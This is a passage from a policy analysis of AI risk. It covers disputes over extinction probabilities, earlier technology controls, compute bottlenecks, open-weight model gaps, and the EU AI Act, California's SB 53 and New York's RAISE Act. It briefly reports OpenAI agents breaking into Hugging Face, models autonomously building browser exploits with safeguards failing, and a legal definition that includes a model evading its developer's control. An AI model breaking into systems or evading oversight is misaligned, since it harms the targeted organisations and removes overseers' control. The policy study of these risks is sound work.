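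### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on numbers like these. Their fullest argument is in their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or by using a reliable theory. Scientists can do both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. There are no similar events and no such theory for human extinction from AI, so a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement.

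Those judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25 and 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent.

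A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, the first would need about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure of scoring better. The same rule heavily penalizes calling an event impossible if it then happens, so an uncertain forecaster is safer guessing high.

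Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that standard, a government would need more than a hunch to justify barring a company from publishing its model.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities work well alongside scenarios and other methods, and that they make people accountable because others can check who has been right about AI's progress. Accountability is a good reason to ask for forecasts about the next few years, but it doesn't answer the objection about extinction, since nobody will be able to check that forecast in time to use the result.

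The objection to precise numbers is sound, and it also undermines any confident claim that the risk is negligible. But a government can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a probability. Suppose it could halve the chance of the invented pandemic for $10 billion a year. The programme would be worth its cost if the yearly chance were above 0.02 percent. If the government declines because it thinks the money would be wasted, it is implicitly assuming that the chance is lower than that.

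This *break-even* calculation doesn't require a full estimate, since the government needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 0.02 percent. Sometimes even that is too hard to determine. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' median forecast of extinction is about 0.04 percent a year, and the superforecasters' is about 0.005 percent. A disaster that killed 10 million people would be more likely than extinction, but the forecasts show how easily two careful groups can end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

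The political argument is strongest against bans and licences. It is much weaker against spending on vaccines or safety research, which costs taxpayers money but doesn't stop anyone from building a model. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this distinction themselves.

### The dispute over "speculative risk"

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate risks by their kind of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if, as with YR4, the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They say nuclear war is different because more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty about what leaders will do over the next decade. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative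 because it depends on assumptions about future AI systems that may prove false.

The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters can't calculate the risk of nuclear war objectively either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 40 percent or more. In a separate dispute, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. A forecaster could base an estimate on the single nuclear conflict of the past 80 years, but would have to abandon it if a president announced an attack on television. Hidden facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could also determine whether a nuclear war happens. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers this a difference of degree.

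The AI Futures Project's second reply is that ignoring speculative risks leads to disaster. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at how fast it was spreading and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" noted that very bad outcomes are rare and that the world usually changes slowly. Many people said at the time that there was no evidence of a coming pandemic, because the forecast depended on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project thinks they should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty.

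The group is right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an AI system is harmless and a 10 percent chance that it carries a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1 percent a year, the same as in the invented example, so the expected loss is also $100 billion.

The distinction is still useful because it affects what to do first. If research can show whether the system is harmless, that research may be worth far more than it costs and may let a government avoid expensive restrictions. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 rather than dismissing it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy. The AI Futures Project accuses them of telling governments not to focus on speculative risks. It says this is its interpretation of their view, and the interpretation is somewhat harsh.

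The Covid-19 example also proves less than the group suggests. In hindsight, it is easy to choose an alarm that was justified, as the group half admits by mentioning the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Forecasters could also compare Covid-19 with earlier pandemics. The example works better as a warning about timing. If infections double every three days, waiting two weeks for better evidence means about 25 times as many infections. With YR4, the possible impact was seven years away, so waiting for another measurement did almost no harm.

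AI falls somewhere between the two. After the attack on Hugging Face, misalignment is no longer speculative, but it is still uncertain whether such failures could ever become catastrophic. Researchers can investigate that, but models are improving so quickly that a study can be out of date within a year. A government that waits for research should therefore set a date for reviewing the results.

### The cost of a false alarm

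Suppose a government blocks a new model for a year, and the model would have brought its users $200 billion in benefits. If the yearly chance of the invented pandemic is 0.1 percent and the ban removes it entirely, the ban prevents $100 billion of expected loss and costs twice that. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance is above 0.2 percent. If developers abroad release similar models anyway and the ban removes only half the risk, the chance has to be above 0.4 percent.

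People may also die because of such a ban. If the model would have helped researchers develop a treatment sooner, saving 20,000 people, their lives alone would be worth $200 billion at the value used for the pandemic's victims. Nobody would know who these people were, so politicians would find them easier to ignore than the victims of a disaster.

Even the possibility of a rule can discourage invention. Gans (2024) cites work by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on implants fell by 35 percent after it seemed that product liability might be extended. Some of the abandoned inventions might have been unsafe, but patients probably lost some useful devices too.

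A false alarm does less harm if the government can quickly lift the restrictions it imposed in response. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, warn that regulations tend to persist, so a temporary restriction may outlast the fear that led to it. Repeated false alarms may also make the public less willing to believe a justified warning.

### Acting without an agreed probability

The precautionary principle offers a way to act without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Its hard form, as Winter and Bullock call it, forbids people from doing anything that might endanger the public until they have proved it safe. They reject this version because every revolutionary technology carries risks and the ban might do more harm than the danger. A softer version, which they attribute to the EU, considers the costs of regulating as well as the costs of failing to regulate. It is more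 reasonable, but it again requires estimating probabilities.

Some scholars defend strict precaution by arguing that extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If so, restricting AI also risks an infinite loss, and the argument no longer favours either side. They add that restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states continue the research.

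Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *robustness*, choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. Incident reporting passes this test, but a ban on open-weight models fails it, because the ban would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They doubt that a compromise would work, because a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other.

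Robustness is a good criterion for choosing the first measures, but a measure shouldn't be rejected just because it isn't robust. A family that insures its house loses money in every year without a fire, but that doesn't make the policy a mistake. Rejecting every measure that would be a burden if the danger weren't real would rule out most kinds of protection against rare disasters. Governments still have to judge whether the burden of such protection is reasonable.

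Winter and Bullock want governments to preserve their options by avoiding heavy rules on AI for now and building the capacity to regulate it later. They think AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, and that governments would need years to hire experts and learn to handle secret information. A government that waited until the danger was obvious would act too late, and might panic and regulate badly. Under their proposal, governments would pay for independent testing, protect employees who disclose dangers, require companies to report on their most capable models, and let an agency update the definition of a frontier model.

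They would spend an "almost unlimited" amount on this. They argue that even with a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, the remaining 5 percent would justify the cost a thousand times over. The invented example supports spending despite a low chance of success, but not on that scale. A $1 billion agency with a 5 percent chance of working would break even if success cut the yearly chance of the pandemic by 0.02 percentage points, which is a fifth of the total if that chance is 0.1 percent. The agency could well be worth trying, but the case for each additional billion gets weaker if the first has already paid for the most useful work.

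Preparation alone also does not prevent a catastrophe. An agency that can test models but has no power to act on the results can only publish a warning, and later regulation cannot undo some mistakes, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock suggest *if-then commitments*, rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a law might require stricter security once a model had given beginners substantial help in making a virus in a controlled trial. Legislators could agree on such a rule even if one of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at one in a million. They would still have to decide how much help counted as substantial and make sure someone ran the trial before the model was released.

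## What special controls on earlier technologies cost and achieved

A licence or a compulsory test restricts a company before its product has hurt anyone. Governments have imposed such controls on several earlier technologies, with very different results. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use some of these cases to argue that extraordinary intervention costs too much. By their test, a measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that people only anticipate, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A mild proposal and a strong one score quite differently:

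| Factor | Voluntary testing before release | A licence for every model |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated harm | Yes, but the company can release the model anyway | Yes, and the company can't release the model without approval |
| People not responsible | A few large developers bear a small burden | Everyone bears it, including a student who builds a spam filter |
| Normal lawmaking | Bypassed if a president acts by order | Respected if a legislature passes the law |

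Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary testing low on the scale and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They were writing about a rumoured executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June. He had refused to sign an earlier version because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS. The version he signed was mild on paper. It gives the government 30 days to examine a new model, makes participation voluntary for companies and rules out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that it also created classified benchmarks, which the National Security Agency administers.

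Within weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *What Should Be Done* (2026), the government had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and had apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. The commentary calls the scheme involuntary licensing in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise describes it as voluntary in name only. Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

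A measure can therefore be more extraordinary in practice than it appears on paper. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test, and an unpublished rule is hard to challenge. A licensing law that Congress had debated would be stricter, but less extraordinary on the third factor.

The second factor depends on the type of danger. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the developer only made the tool, so requiring it to hold a licence burdens the wrong party. But the developer is responsible if its own agents break into another company. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay about misuse, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

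### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of an "abnormal" technology is the nuclear bomb. The basic physics became public soon after 1945, but a country also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the type that bombs use, and weapons makers usually raise that to about 90 percent. Enriching it takes thousands of centrifuges in plants that are hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without bombs let international inspectors track their nuclear material.

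In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, since American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan gave them less reason to build bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and some use of force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in 2025.

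This history weakens one of Kapoor and Narayanan's arguments. They point out that the core techniques of AI are well known, but so was the physics of the bomb, and nonproliferation still slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the material needed to build them was scarce. Their stronger argument is that AI has no equally scarce ingredient. A thief who steals a model's weights, unlike one who steals a warhead, can also make as many copies as there are computers to run them.

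Nuclear power is a closer match for AI because it is useful to civilians and its accidents have been limited. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The containment building that American regulators required worked as intended and kept most of the radioactive material inside, and researchers have found no clear evidence that the accident killed anyone. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that the radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 people.

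The public reaction was much less proportionate. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, although rising costs had already reduced orders before Three Mile Island. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and coal replaced much of their output. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, far more than the radiation from Fukushima is known to have killed.

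An AI accident that does limited damage could have a similar effect. If a hospital's AI system killed a dozen patients, legislators might restrict medical AI that was saving many more, and the restrictions could last for decades. So people who want AI to spread widely also have a reason to support controls that prevent the first serious accident.

### Encryption and bomb-making instructions

In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, fearing that criminals and foreign governments would use it to communicate in secret. Companies needed a licence to export it, so browser makers gave foreign users a weaker version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student broke one in eight days by trying possible values on computers at the institutions where he worked. The government also proposed a chip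 that would let officials unlock private communications, and spent three years investigating the programmer Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program had spread abroad over the internet, without ever charging him.

Court rulings and executive action eventually undid most of these controls. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, and Kapoor and Narayanan treat its history as a warning against restricting useful software. The controls also weakened security after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites, including the National Security Agency's own, into using the weak "export" encryption that programmers had never removed.

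The encryption controls failed because anyone could copy the software and programmers abroad could write their own. Both reasons apply to open-weight models, but one person could write an encryption program on a home computer, whereas training a frontier model takes a large company. Encryption is also mainly a defence, so the case for releasing it freely is stronger than for a model that can carry out attacks, even if that model can help defenders too. Courts may also give model weights less protection than source code. An American court held that Daniel Bernstein's encryption source code was speech, partly because programmers use code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way.

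The law on bomb-making instructions turned out better, because Congress narrowed it before passing it. In 1995, after a bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to stop people from posting such instructions online. Its first draft would have covered any description of bomb-making, possibly including those in chemistry textbooks. The law that eventually passed applies only to people who know or intend that their instructions will help someone commit a crime.

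That law punishes the person responsible and doesn't restrict libraries, so it does well on the second factor. But it does little to stop a bomber who finds the instructions in a library. The EU has therefore also restricted sales of bomb ingredients, including ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in Oklahoma City. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly recommend tracking access to dangerous materials and hiring experts to look for gaps in the controls. Controls on materials work only if the dangerous project needs something physical, so they don't help against hacking.

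Societies have sometimes responded to dangerous technologies by accepting wider government powers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to justify the growth of FBI surveillance. They don't say whether the surveillance did more good than harm.

### Aircraft and medicines

Approval before sale is routine for some ordinary products, though it sounds drastic for software. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and no law had required the company to test it for safety. Congress made safety testing mandatory the next year. In the early 1960s the FDA withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs were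 effective as well as safe.

Part of the burden of requiring drug approval fell on patients who could have used a new drug sooner. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and a typical review fell from more than two years to about one. Much of the delay had come from a shortage of staff rather than from the approval requirement itself.

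Regulators also have to approve each new type of airliner. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, pilot training and accident investigations account for some of that improvement. How well approval works depends on who does it. The American regulator had left much of the work of approving the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

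Kapoor and Narayanan's essay doesn't discuss aircraft or the approval of medicines, and both fit their three-factor test awkwardly. Drug approval is unusual on one factor, because it acts on harm that a new drug has not yet caused. It is ordinary on the other two, because legislators adopted it through normal lawmaking, after earlier drugs had killed people, and the burden falls on the company that would be responsible for any harm. A legislature could therefore license some AI systems without deciding that AI is abnormal.

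Drug law also regulates dangers that arise before a product is sold, which most product law does not. A company must notify the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. A similar rule could apply to tests in which a developer switches off a model's safeguards. It would let an outsider ask about internet access before the test begins, which is earlier than a review of the model for sale would allow.

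### Whether AI has a bottleneck

Approval works for medicines partly because few people can make a new drug at home and give it away. For AI, the equivalent obstacle would be computing power. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could use chips to govern AI, because they can detect large collections of chips, count them and deny them to particular buyers. The supply chain is also narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. By comparison, more than a dozen countries mine uranium. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator would have few to watch.

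Thompson treats letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China as the policy for a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think chip controls are extraordinary, since countries often restrict exports of sensitive goods. But they think the controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though it labels this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released less than seven months later, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability. By Epoch AI's estimate, it took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. A limit on chips could therefore have prevented Grok 4's training and still allowed Kimi K2.5's.

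Controls on chips are even weaker once someone has published a model's weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in 2025 models that fit on a consumer graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year.

Several groups tried to measure in 2026 how far open-weight models were behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, used 16 benchmarks, some of which developers couldn't have seen. The British government's AI Security Institute concentrated on hacking in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,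 for Epoch AI. Their results were:

| Source | Month in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | General | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| UK AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

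The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was about two months behind, not eight. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI estimated the general gap at three months in October 2025 and four months the following May.

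An AI model can trail its rivals by more in a dangerous ability than in general ability. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of web design. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described how British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, and Kimi K3 managed none.

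Even so, Kimi K3 was good enough to be dangerous. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The target was a simulated company network with no active defenders, which many small businesses also lack. UK AISI and CAISI also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Open-weight developers may depend on the leading companies' models. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of *distilling* Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers. If open-weight developers keep up this way, the leading companies are a bottleneck after all, and keeping a new model private would delay its imitators too. But paying customers couldn't use the model either. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that real nonproliferation would require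 governments to restrict access to closed models as well as open ones.

They expect such controls to escalate. A licence for American models would not affect weights that a Chinese company had published, so the government would next have to restrict open-weight models. Then it might want to approve research papers or limit where AI researchers could travel. They ask supporters of restrictions to state in advance where they would stop. That is reasonable, though escalation isn't inevitable. The United States has licensed medicines since 1938 and still doesn't license most consumer goods, such as kitchen knives. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

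### What a few months are worth

If restrictions can't keep a dangerous ability scarce for long, their main benefit is time. UK AISI describes this time as a chance for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. By METR's measure, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If hacking ability grows at that rate, a model six and a half months behind can manage tasks only about two sevenths as long as the best models can, which gives defenders a useful but temporary advantage.

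Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to replace its vulnerable systems and has six months' warning. It will be exposed for the other six. Delaying the attackers' model by two months cuts the exposure to four months. Spending enough to finish the work in eight months cuts it to two, and doing both removes it. The delay doesn't help if the hospital never starts the work. Kapoor and Narayanan's main fear is that governments will restrict models and then neglect everything else.

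"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes restrictions on who can build or obtain frontier AI models as brittle. If safety depends on keeping a model secret, a single leak or a cheaper training method can undo it, and society will have no other defences ready. The essay compares dependence on a few models to dependence on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when worms spread through the many computers that ran it. If only a few companies may build frontier models, only their employees can examine those models closely enough for much safety research.

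Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent for resilience is the internet. In 2000 a 15-year-old Canadian knocked Yahoo and several other large websites offline. Companies then improved their browsers and operating systems, released patches faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Programmers also built *fuzzers*, programs that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into software to make it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether language models call for a different response.

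A fuzzer only finds the crash, and someone with skill still has to turn it into an attack, but AI can increasingly do that part too. In October, according to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied repairs that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of the browser, it turned the repairs into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. Nobody can now withdraw the model, but Firefox's makers can build what Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience by shortening the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

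Many defenders can't adapt as fast as attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the open systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and think restricting advanced models might help in the short run. They also admit that the transition to the early internet was painful and that government action could have reduced the harm.

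Kapoor and Narayanan's most damaging admission is that resilience is politically difficult. It requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and small companies to follow the advice they receive. The American government has been bad at this. Even on transparency and independent audits, which both camps support, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. Restricting AI companies is easier because a president can do it alone and the burden falls on companies that few voters feel sorry for. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer to improve normal policymaking, partly because the next dangerous technology will need it too.

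A fair comparison would therefore judge resilience, like nonproliferation, by how it usually turns out. A government that can't pay for hospitals' security may leave them exposed, however good its plan. But a shortage of money would also weaken a licensing agency. The FDA became faster only when it could hire more reviewers, and the approval process for the 737 MAX failed partly because the regulator had relied on Boeing to check its own work. An agency that licensed frontier models would need staff who understood the models as well as the developers did, and it would have to outbid those developers to hire them.

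## How laws now classify advanced AI

New EU and American state laws make companies that build frontier models study the dangers, write down their precautions and report what goes wrong, but neither the EU nor any state requires a licence to build such a model. These laws don't follow any single view of AI, because lawmakers can regulate particular uses, the models themselves or the companies that build them. Regulating the whole company is still mostly a proposal, published in 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

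| What the rules cover | Analogy | Example | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The use | A medical device, which must be safe for its purpose | The EU AI Act's high-risk rules | A sensitive purpose, such as hiring | Manage risks, keep records, have people oversee the system |
| The model | A hazardous chemical, which is dangerous whatever the buyer wants it for | The AI Act's rules on models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents |
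| The company | A bank, whose collapse would hurt people outside it | Carnegie's proposal | Very high spending on AI research | Let a regulator examine how the company manages risk |

Rules on uses fit the view that AI is like enterprise software or electricity, because they apply only when someone does something risky with it. Rules on models fit the view that a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. The bank analogy is compatible with both views. Banks are ordinary businesses, but governments supervise them closely because other people would bear the losses from their mistakes.

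### Two kinds of rule in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates both uses and models. Its list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants, deciding who gets a loan and marking exams. It also covers AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts. Anyone who sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. All these duties apply to a company that sells a language model as a tool for ranking applicants, but not to someone who uses the same model to write a birthday invitation.

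The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply regardless of how customers use the models. The strictest rules are for models with *systemic risk*, which comes from the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them (including by attacking them as a hacker would), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

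The duties for models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Shortly before that, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that companies could not comply until the technical standards were ready.

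The EU now applies its special rules for the most powerful models but not its main rules for everyday uses. When Arba Kokalari argued in October that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, a large part of the Act would not apply for more than another year. Meanwhile, job applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejects can rely on older laws against discrimination, much as the applicant who sued Workday in California did.

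### What counts as a catastrophe in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the text, has two parts. The first is size: a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second is cause. The model must do one of three things:

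- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Fifty-one serious injuries would meet the law's threshold for harm, which is far below the mass death that people usually mean by an AI catastrophe. The conditions on cause are much narrower. If a faulty model made thousands of banks refuse loans to the wrong people, the loss would not count, however large. An attack on the scale of NotPetya probably would not count either if hackers used a model but directed it closely, because the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. The law also excludes falls in share prices and information that people could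 easily find elsewhere. California has therefore left most ordinary failures to general law and written special rules for a few dangers similar to those described by people who think AI is not a normal technology.

The law places its heaviest duties on *large frontier developers*, which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a new model. Both groups must report critical safety incidents, and neither may punish employees who work on these risks for reporting dangers.

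New York's RAISE Act started out differently. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the final version uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires identical frameworks and transparency reports. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the legislators copied the framework requirements from the Californian law. Some differences remain, including the much shorter deadline for reporting incidents that Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier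 AI Models*, point out:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
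| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's Department of Financial Services also supervises banks and insurers, and its new office can write further rules.

Both laws let each company write its own safety framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's use of this approach. It argues that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait. The companies have most of the expertise, so California trusts them to design their precautions and gives officials ways to check their claims.

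The penalties show trust in companies more clearly than verification. For one violation, California could fine a company with revenue of $20 billion at most $1 million, or 0.005 percent of its revenue. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. SB 53 also penalises a company for breaking its own promises, which gives it a reason to promise less, since a weak framework may be easier to follow than a strong one. California may soon go further. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

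### What a computing threshold misses

In December 2026, Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these models set performance records. A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world without being a "frontier model" under Californian or New York law.

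Anthropic may still be subject to SB 53, because a company that has trained even one model above the law's computing threshold counts as a frontier developer. But a frontier developer must publish a risk assessment only when it releases a model that is itself above the threshold. Anthropic could legally release a more capable model without an assessment if it had found a way to train it with less computing power than the threshold. The law's wider protection for employees covers catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, so an employee could still report a danger in a model below the threshold.

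The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models, but it has the same weakness. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below both thresholds and Grok 4 above both, although Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher. The Commission could designate a model like Kimi K2.5 anyway. California has no such power, but its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and the legislature would have to pass any change.

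A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly if training methods keep improving. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every six months, a model that took 10²⁶ operations when California passed SB 53 could be matched with about 2 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. About six months later, an equally capable model could be trained with less computing than the EU's threshold.

Training compute is also a poor measure of how a developer uses the model afterwards. It stays the same whether the developer runs one agent or a thousand, and whether or not staff switch off the safeguards. A developer can also stay under the threshold by distilling a larger model.

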